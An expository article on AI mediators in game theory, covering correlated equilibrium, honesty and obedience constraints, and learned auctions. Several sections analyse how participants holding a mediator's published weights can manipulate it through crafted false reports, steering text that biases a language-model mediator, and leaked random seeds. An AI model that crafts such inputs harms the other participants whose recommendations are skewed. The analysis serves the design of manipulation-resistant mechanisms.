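# How Participants Can Use a Published Mediator Model's Weights to Manipulate It

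## What an AI mediator does and why its weights might be published

A mediator is a third party that receives reports from several participants and then either recommends an action to each of them or acts for those who let it. One example is a navigation service that spreads drivers over several roads. Game theorists have studied mediators since the 1970s because a mediator can bring about outcomes that the participants could not reach on their own. In an AI mediator, a trained neural network turns the reports into recommendations. The network's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and whoever runs the mediator has to decide whether to publish them. Publishing the weights lets every participant run the mediator privately and see how it would treat them. It also lets them search for false reports that would get them better treatment than truthful ones.

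### Games and correlated equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may involve choosing actions at random.

The game of Chicken shows what a mediator can add. Two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, and each can yield or go. The first number in each cell is driver 1's payoff.

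| | Driver 2 yields | Driver 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3, so they collide one time in nine and each gets an average payoff of 4⅔.

Suppose a mediator draws one of three outcomes, (yield, yield), (yield, go) or (go, yield), with probability 1/3 each, and tells each driver only their own part. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other has heard "yield", and gets 7 by going or 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding gives that driver (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers do best to follow the advice, they never collide, and each gets an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

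*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives this example and the general definition behind it. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. One combination is drawn at random and each player is told their part in it, and no player can gain by departing from that suggestion while the others follow theirs. The 5 apiece is more than both drivers could get by choosing at random among the three Nash equilibria, whatever the odds.

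Whether a driver follows the mediator's advice depends on what the driver believes about the draw. Suppose a driver hears "yield" and thinks the other has heard "go" with probability *q*. The expected payoff is 6 − 4*q* from yielding and 7 − 7*q* from going, so the driver obeys only if *q* is at least 1/3. Under the rule above, *q* is 1/2. If the driver suspected that the mediator draws (yield, yield) eight times in ten and each of the other two outcomes once in ten, *q* would fall to 1/9 and the driver would go. So the drivers need to know the mediator's probabilities, or at least trust a statement of them, for the advice to be worth following.

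### Mediators that recommend and mediators that act

Advice alone can't always get players to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate, includes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so neither would follow a recommendation to cooperate.

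A mediator with the power to act can solve this game. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and behaves in a prespecified way, but cannot force anyone to use it. Here, the mediator would cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. A player who withdraws to defect gets 1, because the mediator then defects for the other player. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and better when the other player also delegates.

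*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) calls a mediator weak if players who opt in can still ignore its suggestion, and strong if it acts for them. The information a mediator accepts matters at least as much for manipulation. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses what it calls a minimal mediator, which accepts only a participant's consent to join, so participants have nothing to lie about. Lying becomes a problem when a good recommendation depends on facts that only the participants know.

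### The honesty and obedience constraints

Suppose each driver also knows privately how urgent their trip is, and the mediator asks them about it. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) describes the standard model for such cases. Each participant *i* has private information θᵢ and sends the mediator a private report, which may be false. The mediator has committed in advance to a rule τ that assigns a probability distribution over sets of actions to each set of reports. It draws one set *a* from that distribution and tells each participant their own action *aᵢ*. Each participant then acts and receives a payoff *uᵢ*(*a*, θ) that may depend on everyone's actions and information.

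The obedience constraint is the condition that no participant gains by ignoring the recommendation received. For every recommendation *aᵢ* that can arise and every alternative action *aᵢ′*,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}, \theta) \mid \theta_i, a_i\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i}, \theta) \mid \theta_i, a_i\right],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. In Chicken this is the comparison of 4 with 3.5 for a driver who hears "yield", and of 7 with 6 for one who hears "go".

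The honesty constraint is the condition that no participant gains by sending a false or crafted report. Write $U_i(r \mid \theta_i)$ for the expected payoff of a participant whose true information is θᵢ, who reports *r* and then follows the advice, while everyone else is honest and obedient. The constraint is

$$U_i(\theta_i \mid \theta_i) \;\ge\; U_i(r \mid \theta_i) \quad \text{for every possible report } r.$$

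A mediator that always sent the more urgent driver first would violate this condition, because every driver would claim to be rushing to hospital. A participant can also gain by lying and then disobeying, even when neither would help alone, so the full condition compares honest and obedient play with every combination of a false report and a plan for departing from the advice.

The number of inequalities depends on what "every possible report" includes. In *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022), a participant may stay silent or send any message that the mediator cannot immediately prove is a deviation, and the equilibrium has to withstand all of these choices. If the mediator asks for a number from 1 to 10, there are ten inequalities for each true value. If it reads free text, *r* can be any string that fits in the box.

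A classic theorem, the revelation principle, shows that any outcome participants can reach in equilibrium by communicating through a mediator can also be reached with a rule under which they all report their information honestly and follow the mediator's recommendations. Theorists can therefore consider only such rules. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular rule, such as one a network learned in training, gives participants an incentive to behave this way.

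The theory also assumes that participants know the mediator's rule. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) explicitly describes the mediator as a special player with no payoff of its own and a "commonly-known strategy". If the rule is a written formula, the operator can meet this assumption by publishing the formula.

### A neural network as mediator

A neural network can serve as a mediator because a mediator only maps reports to probabilities over actions. Ivanov and colleagues trained a network to act for agents who delegated to it. It trained alongside the agents and was rewarded for the total payoff of those who delegated. With that goal alone, some agents could still refuse to delegate, either because the mediator's objective diverged from their interests or because they did better by exploiting those who had delegated. Adding the agents' incentives to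 delegate as constraints on the training objective addressed this in the small games they tried. Because the mediator was a minimal one, the experiments did not test whether agents would report honestly.

Mediators built on language models can take reports in ordinary prose. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground among people who disagree. Each participant writes a paragraph of opinion. One language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, and a second model uses each participant's paragraph to predict how that participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winning statement goes back to the group for criticism and a second round. In experiments with groups of up to five, participants endorsed the machine's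 statements more than those of human mediators. The machine proposes one text to everybody, whereas the mediator in the theory advises each participant privately. It is still relevant here because what a participant writes changes what the system recommends.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes participants give sincere input. They add that some participants might learn to manipulate the result after using the system repeatedly, and they call for research into what strategic behaviour would look like.

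A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple fixed functions. The weights are the numbers in this computation that training has adjusted, and large language models have billions of them. A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then produces a probability for every token that could come next.

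A gradient is the direction and rate at which an output changes as each part of the input changes. Take a toy mediator with one weight, 0.6, which decides who crosses the bridge first from two reports of urgency, *r*₁ and *r*₂. It sends driver 1 first with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6\,(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

If both drivers report 5, *p* is 0.5. The gradient with respect to *r*₁ at that point is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so each extra point of claimed urgency buys driver 1 roughly 15 percentage points. (Reporting 6 in fact gives 0.646.)

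With white-box access, a participant has the weights and can run the model privately, computing gradients like this one exactly and for all parts of the input at once. With black-box access, a participant can only send inputs and see outputs. Driver 1 could still estimate the slope by trying a 5 and then a 6, but each trial is a query to the operator's machine, and the operator can log or limit queries. Ivanov and colleagues note a similar gap in research on learning agents, where a well-known method needs to read the opponent's parameters. Researchers can instead use a model inferred from the opponent's behaviour, but the method then performs somewhat worse.

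### What participants gain from the weights

White-box access has considerable honest uses. Participants can run the mediator on their own case before agreeing to use it, and on as many invented cases as they like. They can test it for bias by submitting the same dispute twice with the parties' names exchanged, or with one side's statement rewritten in another dialect. The dialect test addresses a warning from Tessler and colleagues that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who do not naturally write standard English. They also argue that a system's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. Anyone who distrusts the operator's audit can use the published weights to conduct another.

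Participants can also work out the distribution of recommendations, which their obedience depends on. A driver with the weights can compute that *q* is 1/2 instead of trusting the operator. But the individual draw must stay private. If the operator also published the random numbers behind each draw, a driver who heard "yield" could find out that the other had heard "yield" too, and would then go, getting 7 instead of 6.

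The weights alone do not determine how a mediator will behave. Participants also need the prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the reports, because a different prompt can make the same model favour the other side. They need the surrounding code and settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They also need some assurance that the operator is running the published model, which the operator could provide with secure hardware. An operator who publishes one model and runs another misleads participants about what to expect, which arguably leaves them worse off than knowing nothing.

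### Evidence from language-model agents

The best evidence that a predictable mediator helps AI agents comes from the *CoopEval* benchmark. Tewolde and colleagues had six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, play four social dilemmas against one another and told each to maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the mediation condition, each model first proposed a mediator as a short table, such as "if one player delegates, defect; if two delegate, cooperate". The models then voted on the proposals, saw the full winning table, and chose whether to delegate or act for themselves.

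On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.072 with no mechanism and 0.695 with mediation. Only contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their actions, scored higher, at 0.801. When the researchers simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models spread, the mediation score rose to 1.000 and the score without a mechanism fell to 0.021. The benefit of mediation varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on scored 0.868 under mediation, while GPT-4o scored only 0.243, partly because it sometimes identified the best option and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

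In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde offers "strategic legibility" as one possible explanation for the ranking, meaning that mediation reduces an agent's final choice to whether to delegate to a policy it can see. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the mediator's table was always visible, with no hidden-table condition for comparison. Extrapolating from these tables to a neural network is also a large step. Participants can read and understand a two-line table, but if they download billions of weights, they can run them without being able to read them in the same way. The table's only input was the number of players who had delegated, so players did not submit reports that they could craft strategically.

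Tewolde asks for research on this last point that stress-tests cooperation mechanisms for "robustness to unusual or manipulable inputs". The request follows an experiment with a different mechanism, in which language models received a score for how similar they were to the other player. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher, and it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful evaluation or a random control.

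## When a participant gains from misleading a mediator whose rule is known

Models of mediation have long assumed that participants know the mediator's rule. In 1982 Roger Myerson set out the general problem of a principal who asks several agents for private information and then tells each of them what to do. In 1986 Forges, in *An approach to communication equilibria*, and Myerson, in another paper, extended Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games in which players have private information to report. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) explain in *Interacting mechanisms* that agents in this kind of model know how the principal will turn reports into decisions before they send their own. One exception is *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025), which studies competing principals that tell different agents different things about how their mechanisms work.

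Publishing the rule therefore does no harm to a mediator that meets the honesty constraint, because the constraint already requires honesty to work at least as well as any other report for a participant who knows the rule and calculates perfectly. If a mediator fails the constraint, some false report gives a participant a better outcome than the truth, and publication can help participants find it.

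### A mediator that rewards lying

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example of a mediator whose rule looks fair but fails. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him. A buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. The mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between them.

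| | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller reports $80** | no sale | sale at $90 |
| **Seller reports $0** | sale at $10 | sale at $50 |

Suppose the object is worth $0 to the seller and the buyer is honest. If the seller is honest too, he gets $10 or $50 with equal probability, an average of $30. If he claims the object is worth $80 to him, he sells only half the time, but at $90, for an average of $45.

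Because of this lie, an honest buyer with a value of $100 pays $90 instead of $50, and one with a value of $20 misses a purchase that would have gained them $10. On average, the buyer loses $25 and the seller gains $15. The other $10 is lost because half the time the lie prevents a sale that would have created $20 of value.

The buyer is likewise tempted to claim a value of $20 when it is really $100. If both traders always lied this way, they would never trade, so lying becomes less attractive to each trader the more often the other lies. With Myerson's numbers, there is an equilibrium in which each trader who could gain from lying does so three times in five. Such a trader then expects to gain $18, compared with $30 if everyone were honest, and more than half of the worthwhile trades don't happen.

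### The revelation principle

By the revelation principle, some other mediator can produce the outcomes of this lying equilibrium while everyone is honest and obedient. Myerson's proof builds this new mediator from the old one. The new mediator asks participants for the truth, works out the false reports they would have sent to the old mediator, and applies the old rule to those reports. It then works out what each participant would have done on hearing the old recommendation, and recommends that. Anyone who could gain by lying to the new mediator could also have gained by changing their lie to the old one, which nobody can do in an equilibrium.

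In the trading example, the seller would report "$0", and the new mediator would replace it with "$80" three times out of five. The seller would still expect $18, but he would gain nothing by lying himself.

Copying the lying equilibrium in this way doesn't improve on it, but a designer can search the honest rules for a better one. Myerson keeps the $50 price for the case where the seller's value is $0 and the buyer's is $100. When only one of them has such a favourable value, the mediator recommends a sale with probability *q*, at a price that gives that trader a profit of *y*. Honesty is then a best reply if

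$$0.5\,q\,y + 0.5 \times 50 \;\ge\; 0.5\,q\,(100 - y), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \le \frac{25}{50-y}.$$

The other trader must not make a loss, so *y* can be at most 20. Setting *y* = 20 and *q* = 5/6 allows the most trade. The seller with a value of $0 then expects $33.33 whether he lies or not. To keep the traders honest, the mediator must sometimes refuse a sale that would benefit both sides. This happens one time in twelve overall, whereas in the lying equilibrium the traders miss such a sale about 39 times in a hundred.

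Forges and colleagues explain that when there are finitely many facts and actions, finding the best honest rule is a linear programming problem, a standard kind of optimisation with good algorithms. Ordinary training on examples does not include this step.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, list settings in which results like the revelation principle fail, including those with hard evidence, limited commitment or limits on computation. All three could arise with an AI mediator. A participant might attach a document that others could not have produced, or the operator might change the model after reading the reports. Limits on computation are probably the most serious problem, because the new mediator in the proof has to work out every participant's best lie. For a network that reads prose, this means solving the attacker's search problem for every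 possible attacker.

### Regret

The $15 that the seller gains by lying is an example of regret, the most a participant could gain by replacing an honest report with the best possible other report. Let *Rᵢ* be the set of reports that the mediator accepts from participant *i*, and let *hᵢ*(θᵢ) be the honest report of someone whose true information is θᵢ. Then

$$\text{Regret}_i(\theta_i) \;=\; \max_{r \in R_i} U_i(r \mid \theta_i) \;-\; U_i\big(h_i(\theta_i) \mid \theta_i\big).$$

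Regret cannot be negative, because the honest report is one of the options. The honesty constraint holds exactly when regret is zero for every participant and every θᵢ. For the seller with a value of $0, regret is $15 under the halfway-price rule and zero under the revised one.

This definition assumes that the participant follows the recommendation afterwards. *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) formally states the full condition, which also covers lying and then disobeying. Measuring regret against the full condition requires taking the maximum over plans for disobeying as well as over reports.

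Regret depends on the rule, the payoffs and what the participant believes about the others. Whether anyone has actually found the best false report makes no difference to it. Suppose that the best report a participant can find is *r*_B with black-box access and *r*_W with white-box access. Publication then raises the participant's payoff by

$$U_i(r_W \mid \theta_i) - U_i(r_B \mid \theta_i),$$

which can't exceed the regret as long as being honest remains an option.

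This difference is zero when regret is zero, and close to zero for a rule as simple as the halfway price, because a seller could discover the profitable lie in a few tries without seeing the formula. Publication does the most harm when regret is large and the best false report is hard to find from outside. It does little harm when regret is too small to justify the effort of searching, so a mediator with a small positive regret may be safe enough in practice.

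### Why free text makes the constraint harder to meet

In the trading example, the seller has two possible values and two possible reports. Forges and colleagues call a mechanism direct when the possible reports are exactly the possible facts and the mediator's possible replies are exactly the possible actions. The revelation principle allows a designer to use a direct mechanism, which keeps the list of reports short.

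A mediator that reads prose has a far longer list. When a driver reports urgency as a number from 1 to 10, the designer has only 90 comparisons to check, nine for each true value. If the driver writes a statement of 20 tokens, using a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible statements is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

There are still only ten facts to report. Regret is a maximum over all of these statements, so adding statements can raise it but never lower it.

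Most of the extra strings are gibberish or harmless rewordings. Two statements that give the same urgency in different words should lead to the same recommendation, but a neural network's construction doesn't ensure this. A participant can gain from a single string that the model handles badly, and no operator can test every string.

There are good reasons for a mediator to accept more reports than there are known facts. Prose lets people mention circumstances that the designer of a form would not have thought of. Extra messages can help even in the formal theory. Gerardi and Myerson give an example in which a player has three possible types, and letting the mediator accept five messages from that player makes an additional outcome achievable. However, their example adds only two messages, which is far fewer than 10⁹⁴.

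### Lies, steering text and leaks

A plausible lie is a false report that an honest person in other circumstances would have sent, such as the seller's claim that his value is $80. The operator can't detect this lie from its wording, because a seller whose value really was $80 would write the same thing. The operator can instead check the facts, or change the rule so that the seller no longer gains by lying, as Myerson does.

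Steering text is text that a participant adds to a report to change the recommendation rather than to inform the mediator. A participant can add it while reporting every fact truthfully. It exploits the way the network processes language, so it can work even on a mediator that would give nobody a reason to lie about the facts. But honest participants don't need it, and a mediator that ignored it would lose no information.

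A participant can also gain without sending anything false, by computing what others were told. Some of this inference is harmless, because the obedience constraint already allows for whatever participants can infer from the rule, their own information and their own recommendation. Inference becomes a problem when they can combine the rule with something that should have stayed private, such as the random draw or another participant's report.

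The draw in Chicken comes from a random seed, a starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. Anyone with the seed and the code can repeat the draw. Suppose only driver 1 can do this, and goes whenever both drivers have been told to yield. Driver 1's average payoff then rises from 5 to (7 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5⅓, and driver 2's falls from 5 to (2 + 7 + 2)/3 = 3⅔.

If the operator publishes the seed, both drivers know when the draw is (yield, yield). Each would then go if they expected the other to yield, so (yield, yield) is not a Nash equilibrium and the recommendation fails. If both go, they crash and get nothing. The operator can still announce one of Chicken's Nash equilibria at random, but no way of doing so gives both drivers 5.

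An operator could cause the same problem without publishing a seed by running a language model at temperature zero. The model's recommendations are then essentially a fixed function of the prompt and the reports, so a participant who has the weights and the prompt, and has seen the other side's statement, can compute the other side's advice.

A participant who sees another's report before making his own can gain by lying, even under a rule that otherwise makes honesty the best choice. Myerson's revised rule works only if the traders report to the mediator separately. Suppose the seller's value is $0 and he learns that the buyer has reported $100. Honesty would bring him $50, but claiming $80 would bring an average of 5/6 × $80 = $66.67. If he learns instead that the buyer reported $20, he does better to be honest and expects $16.67. This seller therefore averages $41.67 if he always sees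 the buyer's report first, compared with $33.33 when the reports are separate.

This kind of advantage is already worth a lot of money in cryptocurrency markets. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* how the party that orders transactions can see what other traders have submitted, simulate the results, and insert its own trade just before or after someone else's. In that case the mediator exploits the participants, but a participant who had a mediator's weights and everyone else's reports could run similar simulations. Sun and colleagues also note that users commonly misreport their inputs to a mediator for strategic reasons.

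Participants can use lies or steering text only if the mediator accepts reports. Forges (1988), in *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games With Incomplete Information*, calls a mediator that sends messages but receives none an "autonomous device". Participants have no choice of report, so regret is zero whatever the rule. The original Chicken mediator is of this type, so a participant could exploit it only if the draw leaked. But it can't take account of anything the participants know, such as which driver is on the way to hospital.

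### Steering the mediator in Chicken

The success rates in the next example are invented. Suppose the operator of the Chicken mediator replaces the random draw with a language model, which asks each driver for a short statement before advising them. The statement should have no effect on the draw. If both drivers write something ordinary, each of the three outcomes still has probability 1/3 and each driver still averages 5.

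Driver 1 has found steering text that makes the model recommend (go, yield) with probability *p*. Otherwise the draw goes ahead as usual. The average payoffs become

$$\text{Driver 1: } 5(1-p) + 7p = 5 + 2p, \qquad \text{Driver 2: } 5(1-p) + 2p = 5 - 3p.$$

Driver 2 loses three points for every two that driver 1 gains. The total falls because the usual draw gives the two drivers a combined average of 10 points, while (go, yield) gives them only 9.

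The attack is worthwhile if the expected gain, 2*p*, is greater than the effort it takes, measured in points, plus the expected penalty. Suppose the text works half the time, so that driver 1 gains 1 point per encounter on average. If each attack takes 0.2 points' worth of effort and the operator catches one attempt in ten, the penalty has to be more than 8 points to deter it, which is more than a driver can win in a single encounter. Much of the effort is likely to go into finding the text, which only has to be done once. If that takes 100 points' worth of effort and the text works for a thousand encounters, the effort is only 0.1 points per use, although the operator may replace the model before then.

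#### Why the other driver keeps obeying

Driver 2 might be expected to stop following the advice on learning of the attack. But when driver 2 hears "yield", the probability that driver 1 has heard "go" is now

$$q = \frac{1 + 2p}{2 + p},$$

which rises from 1/2 when *p* is 0 to certainty when *p* is 1. Yielding is the better choice whenever *q* is at least 1/3. Driver 2 therefore has an even stronger reason to obey than before, because disobeying now makes a crash more likely. The mediator can continue to satisfy the obedience constraint while treating one participant badly.

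Real participants may not make this calculation. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review laboratory experiments in which a mediator advised people how to play, and report that the vast majority followed the advice. It is hard to tell from the experiments exactly why.

An operator who looks for biased recommendations may also miss the attack. Suppose driver 1 has a text that always makes the model recommend (yield, yield). The advice in the operator's log would look even-handed. But driver 1 would get 6 by obeying it and 7 by going, so driver 1 would lie to the mediator and then disobey it. Gerardi and Myerson's condition rules out this combination.

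#### When the other driver would rather leave

Driver 2 can do better by rejecting the mediator before the draw. Suppose that this ends mediation for both drivers, and that they then play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each yields with probability 2/3 and averages 14/3. Leaving is better for driver 2 if

$$5 - 3p < \tfrac{14}{3}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

So a text that works only one time in eight is enough to make the mediator worse than useless to driver 2.

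This threshold depends on driver 1 losing the mediator too. If driver 2 ignores the mediator while driver 1 continues to attack and obey, driver 2 does best by always yielding. This gives driver 2 (14 − 8*p*)/3, which is less than 5 − 3*p* unless the attack always works. Forges and Ray describe a related choice in which each player either commits in advance to whatever the mediator draws or picks an action independently. In both cases, the value of opting out depends on what the other player does next. If driver 1 responded to driver 2's exit by going every time, driver 2 would get only 2.

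Driver 1 also has a reason to limit the manipulation. If driver 2 leaves, driver 1's payoff also falls to 14/3, which is less than the 5 driver 1 would have received by being honest. An attacker who expected this would keep *p* at or below 1/9, perhaps by using the text only occasionally, and would gain at most 2/9 of a point per encounter. This attack would be hard to notice, because driver 2 hears "yield" 67% of the time from an honest mediator and 70% of the time when *p* is 1/9. Driver 2 would need several hundred encounters to tell the difference with much confidence.

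#### When both drivers attack

Anyone can download published weights, so driver 2 can look for steering text too. Suppose that both drivers find text that is certain to work when only one of them uses it, and that a fair coin decides the winner when both do. If both attack, each gets 7 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 4.5. Leaving out the cost of the attack, the payoffs are:

| | Driver 2 is honest | Driver 2 attacks |
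|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 is honest** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Driver 1 attacks** | 7, 2 | 4.5, 4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If driver 2 is honest, driver 1 gets 7 by attacking and 5 by being honest. If driver 2 attacks, driver 1 gets 4.5 by attacking and 2 by being honest. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for driver 2. But when both attack, each gets 4.5, which is less than the 5 they get when both are honest and the 14/3 they get with no mediator. The mediator then effectively picks at random who goes first, which the drivers could do themselves by tossing a coin.

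The dilemma does not depend on perfect attacks. Suppose instead that each driver's text works independently with probability *p*, that the coin decides if both work, and that the usual draw takes place if neither does. When both attack, each driver averages

$$4.5 + 0.5\,(1-p)^2.$$

Attacking improves a driver's payoff by 2*p* if the other driver is honest, and by 2*p* + *p*²/2 if the other attacks. Attacking is therefore the better choice for any *p* above zero if carrying out the attack doesn't itself reduce the payoff. When *p* is above about 0.42, two attacking drivers do worse than they would with no mediator.

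An expected loss from attacking, such as a penalty, can change this, but how large it must be depends on what each driver expects the other to do. When the texts are certain to work, an expected loss of more than 2 points keeps a driver honest if the other driver is honest, but it must exceed 2.5 points if the other is attacking. Between those values there are two equilibria, one in which both drivers are honest and one in which both attack. A penalty in that range could fail just because each driver expects the other to attack.

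## Finding the best false report when reports are numbers

If a mediator has positive regret, a participant still has to find a false report that benefits them. When reports are numbers and the mediator's output changes smoothly with them, a participant with the weights can search for one by following the gradient of their gain with respect to their report.

### Gradient ascent on a report

The usual method is gradient ascent. The participant starts from some report *r*, often the honest one, works out how their own payoff changes with *r*, and moves a little way in the direction that raises it:

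$$r \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma \, \frac{\partial U_i(r \mid \theta_i)}{\partial r}.$$

The number γ sets the step size. If a step would leave the permitted range, the participant uses the nearest permitted value. They repeat the process until the payoff stops rising. The true information θᵢ stays the same throughout, because the participant judges each outcome by what they really want.

Suppose a mediator splits a budget between two departments in proportion to the need each reports, on a scale from 0 to 100. Department 1's share and its gradient are

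$$s_1 = \frac{r_1}{r_1 + r_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_1}{\partial r_1} = \frac{r_2}{(r_1 + r_2)^2}.$$

Both departments truly need 50. If both report 50, the gradient is 50/100² = 0.005, so claiming one more unit gains department 1 about half a percent of the budget. With γ set to 1,000, the first step raises its report from 50 to 55, the second to 59.5, and the sixteenth to the maximum of 100. Its share is then 100/150, or 2/3. If the department's utility is simply its share, its regret is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

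This calculation holds the other department's report at 50. A department that doesn't know the other report can average its share over the reports it considers possible. If it thinks 25 and 75 are equally likely, an honest report gives an expected share of 0.533, and claiming 100 gives 0.686.

Nobody needs the weights to manipulate this rule. The gradient is positive whatever the other department reports, so the best lie is always 100. (If both departments tell it, each gets half, and would still get half if one of them needed only 20.)

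The best lie is less obvious under other rules. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) examines proportional fairness, which chooses the division with the highest product of reported utilities. In one example, two agents share one unit of each of two resources. Both value the first resource at 1, but agent 1 values the second at 1/2 and agent 2 values it at 1/4.

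If both are honest, agent 1 gets all of the second resource and a quarter of the first, for a utility of 0.75. If agent 1 claims to value the second resource at just over 1/4, it still gets all of it, plus nearly 3/8 of the first, because the rule compensates it for the low reported value. Its utility rises to almost 0.875, a gain of about 17%. But if it claims 0.24, the rule gives the second resource to agent 2, and agent 1 ends up with 0.625, which is worse than honesty. The best false report therefore depends on what agent 2 reports, and a participant who can run the rule privately has an advantage in finding it.

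Proportional fairness has no simple formula for its output, because the mediator solves an optimisation problem each time. Zeng and colleagues worked out how to compute gradients through that problem, so gradient ascent is possible here too.

### How RegretNet searches for lies during training

Researchers have studied this kind of search most closely in auctions. An auction is a mediator that acts for its participants. Bidders report what each item is worth to them, and a rule determines who gets each item and how much each bidder pays. A bidder's utility is the value of the items they receive minus their payment.

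RegretNet, which Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, is a learned auction with two networks. One gives the probability that each bidder wins each item, and the other sets the payments. The designer wants as much revenue as possible from honest bids, with zero regret. Training therefore minimises

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i p_i\big(v^{(\ell)}\big) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i \hat R_i \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat R_i\Big)^2 .$$

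Here *v*⁽ˡ⁾ is one of *L* sampled sets of valuations, *pᵢ* is bidder *i*'s payment, and *R̂ᵢ* is an estimate of bidder *i*'s average regret. The first term is revenue with a minus sign, and the numbers λᵢ and ρ determine how heavily regret counts against it. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of 128 sets of valuations.
2. For each bidder in each set, hold the other bids at their true values and take 25 steps of gradient ascent on the bidder's own bid.
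3. Subtract the bidder's honest utility from the utility of the lie, which gives the estimated regret.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the objective, so that revenue rises and the lies just found become less profitable.
5. After every 100 batches, increase each λᵢ in proportion to the regret that remains.

Step 2 is the search that a manipulative bidder would run. Dütting and colleagues searched much harder when they tested the finished auctions, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting bids. Average regret was below 0.001 in most of their settings. With one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, RegretNet raised 0.554 on average. The best auction in which bidders can never gain by lying raises 0.550, and RegretNet could exceed that only because a little regret remained.

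Some bidders may have much more to gain than the average, and anyone with the weights can check their own case. But the search in step 2 finds the best lie against one known set of rival bids. A bidder in a sealed auction must choose one lie without seeing those bids, and can expect to gain at most this figure and usually less.

### Searching harder than the designer

A search of this kind can underestimate regret but never overestimate it, because any profitable lie it finds is real but a better one may exist. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, which uses a trained auction's weights to trace which internal features affect revenue and the incentive to lie. The search can miss a better lie because gradient ascent stops at a nearby peak, and a neural network's payoffs can have many peaks. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction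 Design* (2026) gives the same warning about its own regret figures, noting that more starting points or steps may reveal a larger gain.

So a participant with the weights can benefit from any gap between the designer's search and a better one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for RegretNet and two later networks, ALGnet and RegretFormer. It compared the regret found using each network's original test settings to the regret found by a better search. Item values were between 0 and 1, and the regret figures are in thousandths.

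| Auction | Network | Original search | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | RegretNet | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| | ALGnet | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | RegretFormer | 0.59 | 21.65 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | RegretNet | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| | ALGnet | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| | RegretFormer | 5.17 | 365.80 |

RegretNet's numbers held up because its original test was already intensive. RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), had been tested from a single starting bid. In the larger auction, its true regret is at least 0.366, compared with an average payment per bidder of about 2.06. You et al. think its high revenue probably came from sacrificing honesty. Just using ALGnet's settings, which include a much smaller step size, had already raised the regret they found from 0.005 to 0.144.

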